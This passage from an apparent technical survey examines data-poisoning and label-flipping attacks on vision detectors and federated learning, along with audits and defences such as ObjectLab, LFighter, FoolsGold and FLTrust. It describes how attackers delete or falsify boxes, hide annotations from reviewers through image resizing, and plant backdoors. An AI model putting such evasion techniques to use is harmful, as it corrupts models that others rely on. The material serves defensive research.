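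They pasted the cones into between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew the lanes. On new images with the cones, four kinds of lane detector predicted the direction of travel wrongly by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, compared with 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for detectors trained on correct annotations. As few as 20 poisoned images, about 0.6% of the training set, turned the predicted direction by at least 15 degrees. The attack hardly affected predictions on images without the cones.

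Han and colleagues also found a way to make a false annotation look correct to a reviewer. Training programs usually shrink images before using them, so the researchers altered photographs of right turns to show left turns with cones once shrunk. The annotated lanes matched the full-size photographs but not the smaller versions used in training. Auditors should therefore check annotations against the resized images as well.

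### Would testing reveal a disabled class?

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) argue that extensive testing will reveal an attack that makes a detector fail completely on one class without needing a trigger. They give this as their reason for concentrating on attacks with visible patches. They also expect an owner to notice when 20% or more of the training images have false labels, either by inspecting the data or by testing the detector on correctly labelled images.

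Their own experiments support the second point. They repeated the BadDet attack that changes every object's class on 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. With 30% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked on YOLOv3 at most 29% of the time. The detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94% to between 77% and 86%. This score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. In many cases, the detector misclassified objects without the patch at least as often as objects with it, so the false labels themselves probably caused much of the damage.

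An owner who looks only at mAP may not notice a disabled class, because mAP, like mIoU, is an average that changes little when one class among many is lost. If an attack reduced the average precision on one class from 60% to zero, mAP would fall by 20 points on the military dataset, which has three classes, but by only 0.75 points on COCO, which has 80. The drop on COCO would be smaller than the largest loss in the umbrella attack.

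The test annotations also have to be correct. Suppose a test set shows 100 bicycles but an attacker has deleted 60 of their boxes. A detector that finds all 100 will appear to be right only 40% of the time, because the other 60 detections count as false alarms. If the attacker deletes every bicycle box, average precision is undefined for that class and may be left out of the mean, in which case a detector that ignores bicycles would not score any lower for it.

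A conditional attack may go unnoticed even when the test annotations are correct and each class is scored separately. The umbrella attack leaves most people detectable, so the score for "person" should barely change unless the test set has many people under umbrellas. Consistently shifted boxes can also pass at the 0.5 threshold. Liezenga and colleagues' argument therefore applies to attacks that disable a whole class, but an attacker who can alter labels could use either of these methods instead.

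Their proposed defence, also called AutoDetect, detects pasted patches with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Unusual patches are harder to reconstruct, so the method flags images where a small square has an exceptionally large reconstruction error. On COCO, it reached an AUROC of 0.965 with 25-by-25-pixel patches, but about 0.5, no better than chance, with 10-by-10 ones. AutoDetect doesn't use the labels, so it can't detect an attack like the umbrella one, which leaves every image unchanged.

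### Comparing annotated boxes with predicted ones

An auditor can instead compare the annotations with a detector's predictions. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) predicts the boxes in each image with a detector that wasn't trained on that image. It measures the similarity of two boxes mostly by IoU, with a small term for the distance between their edges so that it can still rank boxes that don't overlap.

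| Change to the annotation | What ObjectLab compares | How the change could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | The annotated box with similar predictions of another class | The detector has learned the false class |
| Moved or resized box | The annotated box with the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class | The detector has learned the same shift |
| Deleted box | A prediction with annotated boxes of its class | The detector isn't confident that it sees an object |
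| Invented box | Nothing | No score falls if the detector predicts nothing there |

ObjectLab checks for wrong classes and deleted boxes using only predictions with a confidence above 0.95. In one COCO image, annotators labelled a glass as a "bowl", while the detector predicted "cup" with a confidence of 0.962. The two boxes were nearly identical, so the annotation got a low score. A 100-pixel box shifted by 20 pixels would score about 0.66 for position if the detector predicted the correct box. ObjectLab combines the box scores for each type of error with a softmin, as Lad and Mueller do for pixels, and ranks whole images by the geometric mean of the three results.

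Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed the 100 COCO images with the lowest ObjectLab scores and found real annotation errors in 71. When they ranked images by mean average precision (mAP), only 22 of the worst 100 had such errors. The detector's own mistakes lower mAP even when the annotation is correct. In one image, the detector missed a correctly annotated ball and the mAP was 0, but ObjectLab gave the annotation a perfect score.

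ObjectLab finds fewer errors further down the list. Of the 2,171 COCO images that two other groups had re-annotated, 251 had errors. With the better of two detectors, a reviewer who checked the 251 lowest-scoring images would find about a third of those errors. With the other detector, ObjectLab's AUPRC was 0.27, slightly below the 0.28 of a simpler method that divides each image into tiles.

ObjectLab doesn't penalise annotated boxes that match no prediction, because Tkachenko and colleagues found no extra boxes in the datasets they examined. This is reasonable if annotators are honest, but an attacker could exploit it by drawing a box labelled "person" on an empty road.

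Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues published loss inspection in 2024. The method, cited in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), scores annotations by the detector's losses. In principle, it can detect all four changes. A false class raises the class loss, and a shifted box raises the position loss. An invented box has a high loss if the detector predicts only background there, and a deleted box leaves a confident prediction that matches no annotation. As with single labels, the method fails if the detector has learned the false annotations.

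### Tests on random errors, not deliberate ones

Tkachenko and colleagues tested ObjectLab on natural errors and on 5,000 computer-generated street images. In 22% of the generated images, they deleted boxes, shifted them or swapped their classes at random. Of the 100 images ObjectLab scored lowest, 89 had one of these errors. They didn't test an attacker who makes the same change in every scene of one kind.

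The umbrella attack would probably be much harder for ObjectLab to find. If every person under an umbrella lacks a box, the detector learns to overlook such people even in images it hasn't trained on. The detector that Zhao and colleagues attacked gave these people low confidence scores, so few would pass the 0.95 threshold that ObjectLab requires. If the false class is "stop sign", the detector is likely to predict that class too. As with masks, a detector trained elsewhere on reliable annotations would be a better check.

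### Why missing boxes are harder to judge

A reviewer can see a box with the wrong class, but finding a missing box requires searching the whole image and deciding whether the object should have had one. Tkachenko and colleagues found that COCO's annotators were inconsistent about marking people shown in photographs as "person" and sofas as "chair". An attacker can hide deletions among these inconsistencies. Luo and colleagues make the same point about their attack, since annotators often miss objects in crowded scenes.

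Tkachenko and colleagues estimate that about 5% of COCO images have an overlooked object, 3% have a badly placed box and only 0.7% have a wrong class. An attacker who changed classes in another 1.5% of images would make wrong classes about three times as common, while one who deleted boxes in as many images would increase missing boxes by less than a third. An auditor who knew the original error rates and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would need to check about 300 random images to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra wrong classes. Detecting the extra missing boxes would require about 1,420 images, and each check takes longer.

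Sampling by class can still help, but the auditor has to use the boxes that remain because the deleted "person" boxes can't be sampled. Every image poisoned by the umbrella attack still has an "umbrella" box, so a sample of images with umbrellas would contain far more missing "person" boxes than a random sample. The auditor doesn't know which object the attacker chose, so they would have to repeat this for each class.

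The reviewer should redraw the boxes without seeing the originals, because missing boxes are easy to overlook when correcting an existing list. Tkachenko and colleagues similarly used two independent sets of new annotations for their 2,171 COCO images. They counted an image as wrongly annotated when the new sets agreed with each other but not with the original, and inspected unclear cases by hand. Comparing new annotations with the originals can reveal both invented and deleted boxes, and it doesn't rely on a detector that may have learned the attack.

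## Why labels held by many parties are hard to check

Every check described so far requires someone who can compare examples with their labels. In federated learning, no single party can do this for the whole dataset, because the examples stay with the clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. This protects the clients' privacy but makes a client with falsified labels hard to find.

### A round of federated averaging

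The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own examples, perhaps for one pass through them.
3. Each client returns the changed model and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more examples.

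If client *k* has *n_k* examples and returns the parameters θ_k, the new model is

θ = Σ *n_k* θ_k / Σ *n_k*

Suppose three clients with 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 examples return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for one parameter. Weighted by each client's share of the examples, these values contribute 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35, so the new value is 0.5. The server usually has to trust the example counts that clients report, so a dishonest client can increase its weight by claiming more examples than it has.

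Secure aggregation hides the individual contributions as well. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. In the example, the three clients might send 10.05, −1.90 and −7.65. The server can't learn anything from any one of these numbers, but their sum is still 0.5 because the secret numbers cancel out.

### The checks this removes

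| Check on pooled data | What happens to it in federated learning |
|---|---|
| Re-labelling a random sample | The server has no examples to draw from |
| Comparing annotators on the same item | Each item usually sits with one client, so nobody else labels it |
| Scoring labels by loss, neighbours or class centres | Only the client can calculate the scores, and a malicious client can report false ones |
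| Comparing error rates between sources | The server knows who the clients are but can't count their errors |
| Testing the model on verified examples | It still works, but doesn't show which client caused the damage |

Clients can audit their own labels, for instance by scoring them with a public image encoder. This would find honest mistakes, but a malicious client would skip the audit or lie about the result. The server can compare the clients' updates with each other unless secure aggregation hides them, in which case it sees only how the model changes from round to round.

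### What an update reveals about the labels

An update does carry some information about a client's labels. If a client takes a single training step, the model's general preference for each class changes in proportion to

share of the client's examples with that label − average probability the model gave that class

A server that knows the step size can work backwards from the change. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tried this in *Federated Art Chase* with a model that sorts simple sketches into ten classes. One client held five sketches, each from a different class. Picking the five classes for which the model's preference had risen most, or fallen least, identified four of the five labels. A more elaborate score identified all five, but only when a hand-chosen setting fell within a narrow range.

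Averaging hides most of this. When the server received only the average over five or ten clients, its estimates accounted for 75% of the labels, fewer than the 80% from simply assuming that all ten classes were equally common. The method also works only if clients take exactly one plain training step, and they usually take many.

Even a perfect list of labels wouldn't let the server check them, because it would know that a client had used the label "donut" but not what the sketch showed. Perifanis and Pavlidis also tried to reconstruct the sketches, starting each reconstruction from a public drawing of the recovered class. One private sketch labelled "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, but its reconstruction was a neat triangle. A circle falsely labelled "donut" would probably be reconstructed as a donut, which would seem to confirm the false label.

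### Honest clients with unusual data

False labels produce unusual updates, but so do unusual examples with correct labels. Suppose a new model gives every photograph a probability of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "car". The formula above gives the following changes after one step:

| Client | Change for "truck" | Change for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, half trucks and half cars | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, only cars | −0.5 | +0.5 |
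| Malicious, only trucks, all labelled "car" | −0.5 | +0.5 |

On this measure, the malicious client looks the same as the honest one that has only cars. The rest of their updates will differ, because the malicious client trains the model to classify truck-like shapes as cars. But the server doesn't know what either client's photographs show, and an honest client whose "cars" are mostly large vans could send a similar update.

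Data that differ in this way from client to client are called heterogeneous. In FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each writer is a client, people contribute very different amounts of data in different styles. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that most datasets used in this research were not designed for federated learning, so researchers have to divide them among clients artificially. Some studies give each client only two of the ten handwritten digits. The division determines how similar the honest updates are, and therefore how much a malicious one stands out. A defence that does well when all clients have similar data may do badly with real clients.

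Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that a server can't always distinguish a client with flipped labels from an honest client with unusual data. In a simplified version of their argument, one of ten clients is malicious. Nine clients send update P and one sends update Q. If the client that sent Q flipped its labels, the server should follow P alone. If that client is honest and has unusual data, the attacker is among the nine that sent P, and the server should give Q a weight of one ninth. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so any rule that doesn't know who is honest will produce the same result for both and be wrong in at least one.

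### When a plain average does better than a filter

Researchers have designed many robust aggregators, which replace the average with a rule that removes or shrinks unusual updates. Peng and colleagues compared several of them with the plain mean. Their attackers could falsify any share of their labels but otherwise trained as instructed. The analysis, which also makes standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the noise in training, depends on three quantities:

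- δ is the share of clients with falsified labels.
- ξ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It measures how much the honest clients' data differ.
- *A* is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that same honest average. It measures how much disturbance the false labels can cause.

The result for the mean follows from simple arithmetic. The mean of all the gradients is (1 − δ) times the honest average plus δ times the poisoned average, so it misses the honest average by at most δ*A*. A robust aggregator misses it by at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and on δ. Peng and colleagues measured the final error by the squared length of the gradient that remains on the honest clients' data after long training. Its upper limits are proportional to

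δ²*A*² for the mean and ρ²ξ² for a robust aggregator

If the honest clients have similar data, ξ is small and the robust aggregator has the better guarantee. If their data differ so much that ξ is about as large as *A*, the mean's guarantee is as good or better. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, then has a limit proportional to δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². With 30% of clients poisoned, this is 6.25 times the limit for the mean, ignoring constant factors.

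Peng and colleagues showed that ξ and *A* can be of similar size in softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. A false label doesn't alter the input and can change the gradient with respect to any class's score by at most 1, so the size of the inputs limits *A*. It also limits ξ, which comes close to that limit when each honest client's data all belong to one class that no other honest client has. In that case, flipped labels can't look much more unusual than honest data.

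Filtering can discard honest updates when clients hold different labels. In one example, ten clients each hold a different digit, and a new model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The client with the 3s changes the preference for "3" by +0.9, and the other nine change it by −0.1. One of those nine is malicious and labels its 9s as "0". The average over the honest clients is +0.011, and the plain mean over all ten is 0, which is close. The trimmed mean drops the +0.9 as an extreme value and returns −0.1, so it discards the value from the only client that has any 3s. The same happens for the seven other digits that only one client uses as a label. For "0", the digit under attack, trimming helps by lowering the result from 0.1 to 0.025.

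In the main experiments, one client in ten either changed every label *b* to 9 − *b* or replaced each label with the one the current model gave the lowest probability. When each client held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate method for softmax regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. All methods were still less accurate than training without an attack, as expected, because no honest client had the malicious client's class.

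A second set of tests varied how much the clients' data differed, using a parameter β that controls how evenly each class is spread over the clients. A smaller β means greater differences. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point, FABA removes the updates furthest from the average, and LFighter groups the updates and discards the group it flags as suspicious.

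| β and attack | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all the malicious client's labels flipped | 94.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.1, all flipped | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.05, all flipped | 85.7% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.03, all flipped | 83.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| 0.01, all flipped | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |
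| 0.01, no labels flipped | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

In the last row, nobody had changed any labels, but the robust aggregators still scored 3 to 14 points lower than the mean aggregator because they treated honest clients' updates as suspect.

The rest of the table and the theory both support a narrower claim than the paper's title. With all the malicious client's labels flipped, the mean was the best method only at β = 0.01. At 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, where clients' data already differed a good deal, LFighter beat it by 8 to 11 points. Under a weaker attack, with 60% of the labels flipped, the mean was also best at 0.05 and 0.03. The theory guarantees that the mean does reasonably well when clients differ greatly, but it doesn't show that every filter must do worse, because the limits for the robust aggregators are upper limits.

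Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the false labels disturb training about as much as the differences among honest clients do. A server would find this advice hard to follow because it would need to know which clients are honest to measure either quantity.

### Clients that send invented updates

The case for the mean no longer holds if clients can send any update they like. Suppose nine clients send +1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −109. The mean is −10, and the tenth client could have made it any other value by sending a different number. If that client could only falsify labels, it could shift the ten-client average of a class preference by at most 0.1 in a single step. Peng and colleagues state that their limit on *A* doesn't hold for arbitrary updates. The limit can also fail when attackers alter both inputs and labels,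 because larger inputs produce larger gradients.

A server can rarely rule out that clients tamper with the training as well as the labels. To do so, it would need to control the software on each client or have some other reason to believe that the training ran as instructed. Hospitals using a locked system might meet this condition if the threat is a dishonest annotator, but anonymous phones would not.

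The theorem also covers only the overall loss on honest data. A targeted attack on a rare class could do serious damage while raising that loss very little, and a backdoor may raise it by almost nothing.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that plain averaging can withstand poisoning in realistic federated systems. According to Peng and colleagues, that work considered cases where fewer than 0.1% of clients were poisoned and offered no theory.

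### Averaging without a server

The same four researchers later extended the analysis to networks without a server, in which each client exchanges models only with its neighbours (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*). They found that the layout of such a network strongly affects robust aggregators. For example, a client with two neighbours, one of them malicious, gets a third of its inputs from an attacker, counting its own model, even if only a tenth of the whole network is malicious.

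If honest clients' data differ enough, the error of the best robust aggregators in a certain class grows with the square of the largest malicious share any honest client faces locally. With a suitably weighted mean, repeated averaging spreads each client's influence evenly, so the error grows with the square of the malicious share in the whole network.

The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and trained models on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the clients held different classes and the malicious client cut the honest ones off from each other, several robust aggregators, including the trimmed mean, FABA and LFighter, lost a lot of accuracy, and the weighted mean did best. When all clients had similar data, the robust aggregators did at least as well as the weighted mean in most tests and sometimes better. These results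 confirm the pattern in a new setting, but they also assume that attackers change only their labels.

### Why the share of a class matters more than the share of clients

Both analyses by Peng and colleagues count malicious clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that the number of malicious clients can be a poor guide to the effect of a targeted attack. They took a network that already classified sketches with 97.5% accuracy and trained only its last layer across ten clients for 50 rounds. Each client held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, in very different mixes of classes. The malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

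| Malicious clients | Their share of all training examples | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five malicious clients had no effect, although they held half of all the training examples, while three raised the attack success rate to 12.6%. The three did better because the researchers picked the malicious clients at random for each test, and that group happened to hold most of the circles.

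Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that federated averaging with a frozen network behaves roughly like training on all the clients' data at once. The model therefore learns that circles are donuts only if most of the circles in the combined data have that label. As in the truck example at the start, the outcome depends on the share of wrong labels among similar inputs.

Relabelling 64% of the circles affected only about one test circle in eight, which is a little surprising. The attack's effect was still growing slowly when training stopped, and the network had already learned from thousands of correctly labelled circles. The clients also held unusually difficult sketches, so the relabelled circles may not have looked much like the test circles. A model trained from scratch might have been more vulnerable. The experiment covers one pair of classes with one run per setting, so the exact figures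 matter less than the reversal between three clients and five.

The researchers also tested a backdoor attack in which each malicious client added a small white pattern to a fifth of its sketches and labelled them "donut". The attack's success rate rose steadily with the number of malicious clients, from 21.9% with three to 31.3% with five. Every additional malicious client contributed because the attack doesn't need any particular class of sketch. It lowered accuracy on sketches without the pattern by at most 0.8 percentage points.

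The result on circles is a problem for federated systems whose defences assume that only a few clients are malicious. Suppose 200 hospitals train a model together, and three specialist centres among them hold 70% of the scans of a rare tumour. Those three are only 1.5% of the clients, but they could determine what the model learns about that tumour. The server may not know this, because it can't see how the scans are distributed. If it removes unusual updates, it may well remove those from the specialist centres even when the centres are honest.

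### The limits for a single pool

Theoretical work on corrupted training data helps to explain what an auditor gains from knowing where labels came from. In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied an attacker who may replace each training example with some fixed probability. They showed that a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε only if the corrupted share is below

ε/(1 + ε)

If a share α of the examples is corrupt, no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α). At 10% corruption the limit is 11.1%, and collecting more data doesn't lower it.

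Suppose two possible rules agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a share ε of the honest data. The attacker controls a share α of all examples and makes each of them an input of that kind with the wrong label. Correct labels for that kind of input then appear at a rate of (1 − α)ε and wrong ones at a rate of α. If ε = α/(1 − α), the two rates are equal and the data look the same whichever rule is true. Any learner then has to guess between the rules, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of ε.

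This attacker can invent inputs, but attackers who only change labels can do at least as much damage if they choose which ones to change. If they can change 3% of the labels, they could pick a kind of vehicle that makes up 6% of the photographs and flip half of its labels. The labels for that vehicle are then evenly split, so the learner risks an error of 6%. Bshouty and colleagues (2002) later proved a matching limit of 2α for attackers who choose which examples to corrupt.

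These worst cases assume that the learner has only the corrupted data. A person can settle the dispute at once by looking at photographs of the vehicle, which is why a small trusted set is so valuable.

### What known sources add

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that the limit doesn't apply when the data come from several known sources, provided that fewer than half the sources are corrupt and the honest ones all draw from the same distribution. A learner can then get arbitrarily close to the best possible error if each source supplies enough examples, even if the corrupt sources falsify everything they send.

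Their method compares the sources in pairs. The distance between two sources is the largest gap that any model could show between its error rates on them:

*d*(*S*₁, *S*₂) = max over models *h* of |error of *h* on *S*₁ − error of *h* on *S*₂|

Suppose trucks make up a tenth of each source's photographs and one source labels every truck "car". A model that classifies everything correctly has an error of 0 on an honest source and 0.1 on this one, so the distance between the two sources is at least 0.1. Two honest sources also differ by chance, but the difference shrinks as they supply more examples.

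The method keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains on the sources it keeps. Since fewer than half are corrupt, each source it keeps must be close to at least one honest source. Any corrupt source that passes this test has had its data changed too little to harm overall accuracy much.

With *m* examples from each source, *k* honest sources and a corrupt share α, the extra error is at most about

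1/√(*km*) + α/√*m*

ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten sources of 1,000 examples, three of them corrupt, this comes to 0.021, compared with 0.032 for an honest party that uses only its own 1,000 examples. Honest parties can therefore gain from sharing data even when some of the others are malicious.

Konstantinov and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if the learner merges the sources first. When three in ten sources are corrupt, there are cases in which any method that ignores which source each example came from has more than a 5% chance of an error above 5.4%, however many examples the sources supply. Adding more sources doesn't make up for having few examples from each, because it's hard to tell whether a small source is corrupt or just differs by chance. A thousand annotators with ten labels each are therefore harder to check this way than ten annotators with a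 thousand each.

The guarantee covers average error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. A source that flipped 0.6% of its labels, the share in the smaller FLIP attack, might be only 0.006 away from an honest source. Two honest sources typically differ by more than that by chance, about 0.01 if each has 1,000 examples and a model makes errors on 5% of them. The proof also doesn't account for the computation needed to calculate the distances.

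The assumption that honest sources are alike is the biggest obstacle in federated learning. If a specialist hospital sees different patients, more data won't shrink its distance from the other sources, and the method may reject it. Konstantinov and colleagues cite work by Qiao (2018) on sources that have different inputs but follow the same labelling rule. In that setting, one can learn a good model for each source, but not a single good model for all of them.

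A federated server also can't calculate these distances itself, because they require the examples. It could send test models to the clients and ask for their error rates, but a malicious client could invent the answers. With secure aggregation, the server knows who took part but sees only the total, so it is in nearly the same position as a learner who has merged all the sources.

The practical lesson is therefore most useful to someone who holds the data. A company that buys labels from ten vendors can compare the deliveries, as long as each label is still marked with its vendor's name. If the company shuffles the labels into one file and discards the names, it can no longer make this comparison and faces the limits for a single pool, even though the images and labels are the same.

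## Screening clients in federated training

A server without access to its clients' labels can still screen the updates they send. It can look for the changes that false labels produce, compare updates with each other or with trusted data, or track each client over several rounds. Most of these methods require access to individual updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation. All of them can exclude honest clients by mistake.

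### Changes in the output layer

The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class and multiplies them by an image's features to get that class's score. Training on one example changes the weights of class *i* in proportion to

(*y_i* − *p_i*) × features

where *p_i* is the probability the network gives the class, and *y_i* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a truck 0.6 for "truck", 0.3 for "car" and 0.1 for "bus".

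| Label on the photograph | Change for "truck" | Change for "car" | Change for "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Car | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The false label reverses the direction of the change for the two classes involved and does not affect the change for the third. Because the features also carry information, a client that relabels its trucks as cars changes these weights differently from an honest client that has only cars.

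Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, plot clients' updates to look for differences between malicious and honest ones. They keep only each update's weights for the class they suspect is under attack, collect these over many rounds, and use principal component analysis to reduce each set of weights to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. In their tests, 2% to 20% of 50 clients flipped labels in CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate groups, even when only 2% of clients were malicious.

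Every client in these tests held a random share of the same data, which made the honest updates unusually alike. Tolpegin and colleagues also give no detection rates. Someone has to decide from the plot which group is malicious, and if the class under attack is unknown, the server needs a separate plot for each class.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) automated the decision with a method later named LFighter. They first measured how much of an update a flip affects by training one client's network, which had about 11 million parameters, once on its true labels and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. The directions of the two complete updates differed by only 0.4 degrees, but the parts for the cat and dog outputs differed by 115 degrees. A filter that compares whole updates can therefore miss a flip that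 is obvious in the last layer.

When clients have fairly similar data, LFighter works as follows in each round:

1. The server adds up the size of the changes to each class's weights over all clients and picks the two classes with the largest totals.
2. It keeps only the weights of those two classes and sorts the clients into two groups by similarity.
3. It scores each group by multiplying its share of the clients by its spread, which is the average, over its members, of the largest angle to any other member.
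4. It discards the group with the lower score and averages the other clients' updates.

Suppose 20 clients split into groups of 14 and 6, with spreads of 80 and 40 degrees. The scores are 0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the server discards the group of six. A small spread lowers a group's score because attackers with a common aim tend to send similar updates.

Jebreel and colleagues tested the method in six set-ups, using handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and film reviews. They report that it protected the attacked class in all six, with up to half of the clients malicious. The method doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, but it assumes that they make up no more than half of the clients holding the attacked class. Three malicious clients that hold most of a rare class could break that condition.

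LFighter also discards a group when there is no attack. If 20 honest clients split into groups of 12 and 8, with spreads of 80 and 75 degrees, the scores would be 48 and 30, and the server would lose eight honest updates. This does little harm if the other twelve clients have similar data, but otherwise the server may lose information that no other client can supply. That probably explains why LFighter did much worse than the plain mean in the earlier test with very different clients and no attack.

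For clients that each hold a single class, Jebreel and colleagues use another version that can form many groups. If two groups favour the same class, it discards the smaller. It also discards every client that fits no group, so it would probably exclude an honest client that is the only one holding a class. Their test didn't include this case, because ten clients held each digit. The server also has to know which version to use. One suggestion is to ask clients which classes they hold, but a malicious client could lie.

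### Updates that are too alike

An attacker can increase the effect of a label flip by using several accounts. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a different digit. When they added one client whose 1s were all labelled "7", the model classified 35.9% of test 1s as 7s. With two such clients, the share rose to 96.2%, because they outweighed the only honest client with 1s.

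Their defence, FoolsGold, treats this kind of agreement as a sign of coordination. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, since updates from a single round vary a lot by chance. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It then reduces the influence of clients whose totals closely match another's. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, which an attacker can change without weakening the attack.

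FoolsGold needs no trusted data and no estimate of the number of attackers, but each class must appear in at least one honest client's data. It also assumes that honest clients differ from each other more than attackers do. A lone attacker has no other attacker to match, so this rule would not flag it. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. A thousand clients would require 499,500 comparisons.

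FoolsGold can fail badly when honest clients have similar data. Jebreel and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 100 clients and found that FoolsGold let the attack succeed almost every time. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up in which 40% of clients swapped their labels in pairs, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. With FoolsGold, the model's accuracy averaged 0.36% over the training rounds. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model must have learned the swapped labels, evidently because FoolsGold suppressed the honest majority and kept the attackers.

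By contrast, FoolsGold worked well on CIFAR-10 when Jebreel and colleagues divided the images evenly among clients. They suggest that honest clients' updates were less alike because CIFAR-10 photographs vary more than handwritten digits.

### Comparison with trusted data

If the server has a small trusted set, it can judge each update against that. *FLTrust* (2020) calls this a root dataset, and the server's operator has to collect it independently of the clients. In each round, the server trains on the root set to produce an update of its own. It then gives each client the weight

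max(0, cosine similarity of the client's update and the server's)

A client whose update points away from the server's gets a weight of zero. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so a client can't gain influence by sending a very large one. The FLTrust paper reports tests on six datasets in which the model was as good as one trained by plain averaging without an attack, even when a large share of the clients were malicious and adapted to the defence.

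The root set has to resemble the clients' data. Suppose it contains equal numbers of trucks and cars, while one honest client has only ambulances. A new model gives each of the three classes a probability of one third. The server's update changes the model's scores for "truck", "car" and "ambulance" by +1/6, +1/6 and −1/3, and the client's changes them by −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3. On this part of the update, the two point in exactly opposite directions, so the server could give no weight to the only client with any ambulances.

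Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, use trusted data more cautiously. They apply each client's update to the current model on its own and measure how much accuracy changes on 1,000 images held by the server. An honest client with unusual data may lower accuracy in this test, so they compare it with the other clients in the same round:

score = (client's change − median change) / typical spread of the changes

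The server rejects an update if its score is below −3.5. If the median change is −2 percentage points and the spread is 1.5, an update that lowers accuracy by 6 points scores −2.7 and passes, while one that lowers it by 10 points scores −5.3 and fails. The server also rejects updates that are unusually large or point in a very different direction from the others. It then trims the extreme values from the remaining updates and averages the rest, weighting each client by its record.

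The experiments used 50 MNIST clients, ten of them malicious, and repeated each test five times. The malicious clients raised every label by one, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0.

| Result | Clients' data moderately different | Clients' data very different |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plain mean | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy, weighting by trust without rejecting anyone | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy, with screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |
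| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Honest updates rejected | 9.7% | 23.1% |

Each round used ten clients, on average eight honest and two malicious. The server therefore rejected slightly more honest updates than malicious ones when the clients' data were very different. Weighting clients without excluding any gave the same or better accuracy. Shrestha and Joshi argue that rejection is still useful if accepted updates earn credit or payment. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the rejected honest clients were mainly those with small or unusual datasets. Their test measures overall accuracy, which an attack on a rare class would barely change.

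*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) studied a related signal in network intrusion detection. Three clients each trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to separate attacks from normal traffic. One client reversed up to 60% of its labels. Its forest's accuracy on a shared test set fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the combined forest was hardly affected because the honest clients' trees outvoted the malicious ones.

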